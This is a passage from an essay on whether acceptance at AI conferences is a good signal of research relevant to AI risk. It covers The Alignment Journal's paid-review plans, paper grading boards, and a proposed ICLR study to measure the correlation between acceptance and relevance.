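The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produces much of its own evidence. It tests leading models, sometimes before their release, for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or dangerous biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute doesn't have to wait for a paper to learn what a new model can do. But it needs access to the models, and its tests can find only the abilities its staff decide to look for.

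Epoch AI lists an AI model as notable in its public database if the model meets any of several criteria, such as improving on the best result on a recognized benchmark, gathering more than 1,000 citations, having historical importance or being very widely used. Conference acceptance is not one of the criteria. Using several criteria makes sense when each is a weak signal, because a model that one misses can still qualify under another. But the criteria apply only to models, so a finding that a common safeguard fails would not qualify under any of them.

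None of the three has published an estimate of how many important results its method misses. Each also depends on experts who know the field and hear about new work from colleagues. That probably works well for results from famous laboratories and less well for preprints by unknown students.

### A journal with paid reviewers

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to build a separate venue for part of this work. Its subject is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open for submissions. It has eight senior editors, and its website then listed four papers under review, two of which had no reviewers yet.

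In *An Alignment Journal features and policies*, the journal's managers complain that conference reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated, so they plan to pay for reviews and expect each to cost $500 to $2,000. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600.

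The managers consider an average of $3,000 per paper reasonable. At that price, reviewing all of NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $65 million, while reviewing only the 647 most promising papers from a screen would cost about $1.9 million. Careful paid review is therefore more realistic as a second stage, after a cheaper method has reduced the number of papers.

Each published paper also comes with a reviewer's summary of its strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it. ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, tried this format first and spent about $850 per paper on reviews and summaries. One ODYSSEY paper, by Aryeh Brill, used a mathematical model to argue that general abilities emerge abruptly once an AI model reaches a certain size. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, explained that nothing in the mathematical model learns, and that it is unclear how far to believe it as an account of general intelligence.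 A reader who saw only Brill's abstract could easily have become too confident that abilities will appear suddenly. A summary like Saurous's is therefore much more useful for triage than knowing only that a paper was accepted.

The Alignment Journal's scope is narrower than AI risk. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, a paper's claim should remain significant after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The editors decline some work without review, including capability tests that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance and attacks on safeguards that do not engage with theory. METR's measurement of how long a task AI can complete might well fall outside this scope, and so might a plain demonstration that a popular safeguard breaks. The editors welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models, impossibility proofs, and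 refutations of published results.

The scope is reasonable for a new journal with few editors, and such theoretical work is often a poor fit for conferences. But the results that should most change an estimate of what AI can do this year will have to be published elsewhere.

There are also objections to having a separate venue. The journal is archival, so a paper published there cannot also be published at a conference. A student looking for a job may prefer NeurIPS, which employers know. Reviewers from one small community may share its blind spots. The managers hope to recruit reviewers from neighboring fields and let any researcher volunteer to review a listed paper, but this would help only if outsiders agree to review.

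Paying reviewers creates further difficulties. The managers expect arguments about which reviews count as excellent, and they worry that other academics will see the payments as researchers handing philanthropic money to each other. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute would be obvious reviewers, but most cannot accept payment. Low-quality AI-written submissions could also take up the editors' time. Riedel, one of the managing editors, expects to reject them by hand at first.

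A successful journal could eventually draw safety work away from the main conferences, so that ordinary reviewers would see less of it. This is not yet a problem, because the journal has only four papers under review, while ICLR and ICML had nearly a thousand safety papers this year.

*A Case for Paper Grading Boards* (Silver, 2026) proposes replacing journals with boards that never reject a paper. Authors would submit each paper once, to one board, and get a public report card with grades for novelty, predicted impact and other qualities. Boards could easily add a grade for importance to AI risk, and someone could then sort every paper by it. But reviewers' grades would be about as noisy as their scores are now, and authors who got a low grade by bad luck would be stuck with it, whereas now they can try another conference.

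### Whether to rely on conferences anyway

The best argument for using conference decisions is that around four people with some training have already read each paper, and few organizations concerned with AI risk have the resources to repeat that work. A policy adviser who cannot follow the mathematics has no better way to judge thousands of papers. Reviewers also remove some weak work, while a reader who relied on social media would get papers selected for fame and alarm.

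Public reviews strengthen this argument because they contain information that the final decision leaves out. A reader can look for a reviewer who called a result surprising, even if the other three were unimpressed. A lukewarm review can also help. The least enthusiastic reviewer of the GPT-3 paper asked the question that mattered most for AI risk.

All of this supports using acceptance as a starting point, but not ignoring everything else. At r = 0.2, someone who reads only accepted papers misses more than half of the relevant submissions, along with everything that companies and independent researchers never submit. The missing results are also unlikely to be a random sample. If reviewers tend to overlook replications, rough demonstrations and work on unfashionable dangers, this reader will underestimate the same kinds of risk every year, no matter how many accepted papers they read.

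Review decisions also come late. Waiting for them makes sense for a complicated proof that few people can check, but if anyone can run a demonstration in an hour, running it makes more sense than waiting.

A reader with 500 hours a year might therefore spend most of them on the papers and reports that seem most relevant to risk, whether or not a conference accepted them, and use conference decisions to choose between those that seem about equally relevant. Some of the time should go to accepted papers outside the usual safety topics, because a paper on an inexpensive training method may matter a great deal without mentioning safety. How to divide the hours depends on r, which someone could measure.

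### A study that would measure r

ICLR is the best place for such a study because its rejected and withdrawn submissions are public. A panel of experts on AI capabilities and safety would rate a sample of anonymous submissions after the deadline and before the decisions, without seeing the reviews. The experts would also report whether they had already come across each paper or guessed its authors, so the researchers could check whether fame influenced the ratings.

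Experts can rate a paper by how much its main finding would change their forecasts. This method follows the definition of a risk-relevant result and is better than asking "How important is this for AI risk?", which would produce answers about topic and tone. Each expert first gives probabilities for perhaps ten concrete statements, for example that a certain type of safeguard will stop most attacks in 2028, or that a university group will be able to train a model with a given ability by then. After reading a paper, the expert assumes its main finding is true and gives the probabilities again. The paper's rating is the largest change in any of these probabilities. An extra question would cover any danger that the statements leave out.

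To estimate r itself, 400 randomly chosen papers would be enough. The standard error would be about 0.05, so the study could distinguish an r of 0.2 from one of 0.05. Disagreement among the experts would make r look smaller than it is. If the average rating of three experts had a reliability of 0.56, an observed correlation of 0.20 would imply a true one of 0.20/√0.56, or about 0.27.

A random sample of 400 would contain only about four relevant papers, too few to measure the detection rate. The researchers would need a second sample, chosen by a quick screen of all the abstracts. The top 3% of ICLR 2026's 19,525 submissions would be 586 papers. If the screen's correlation with relevance were 0.5, about 52 of those would be relevant, and the study could estimate their acceptance rate to within 14 percentage points. The screened sample would favor results that look important from the abstract,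 but the researchers could use the random sample to check roughly whether the screen missed many other relevant papers.

The samples total 986 papers. If three experts each spent an hour on every paper, the study would take about 3,000 hours and cost around $300,000 at $100 an hour. Having language models rate the same papers would add very little to the cost and provide a direct test of AI scoring, which nobody has published. If ICLR also asked its own reviewers a separate question about risk, and their answers matched the panel's ratings much better than the review scores did, the conference would have an inexpensive way to flag relevant papers.

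The panel could be wrong too. Experts in 2017 might have rated the Transformer paper as a modest advance in translation. The researchers should publish the ratings and return to the same papers after two or three years to see which findings held up and which ones forecasters say changed their estimates. They should also decide beforehand what they would conclude from each outcome. If r is near 0.05, people looking for risk-relevant results can stop checking whether a paper was accepted. If it is near 0.5, they can start with the accepted papers but should put their effort into finding the quarter of relevant papers that the committees rejected.
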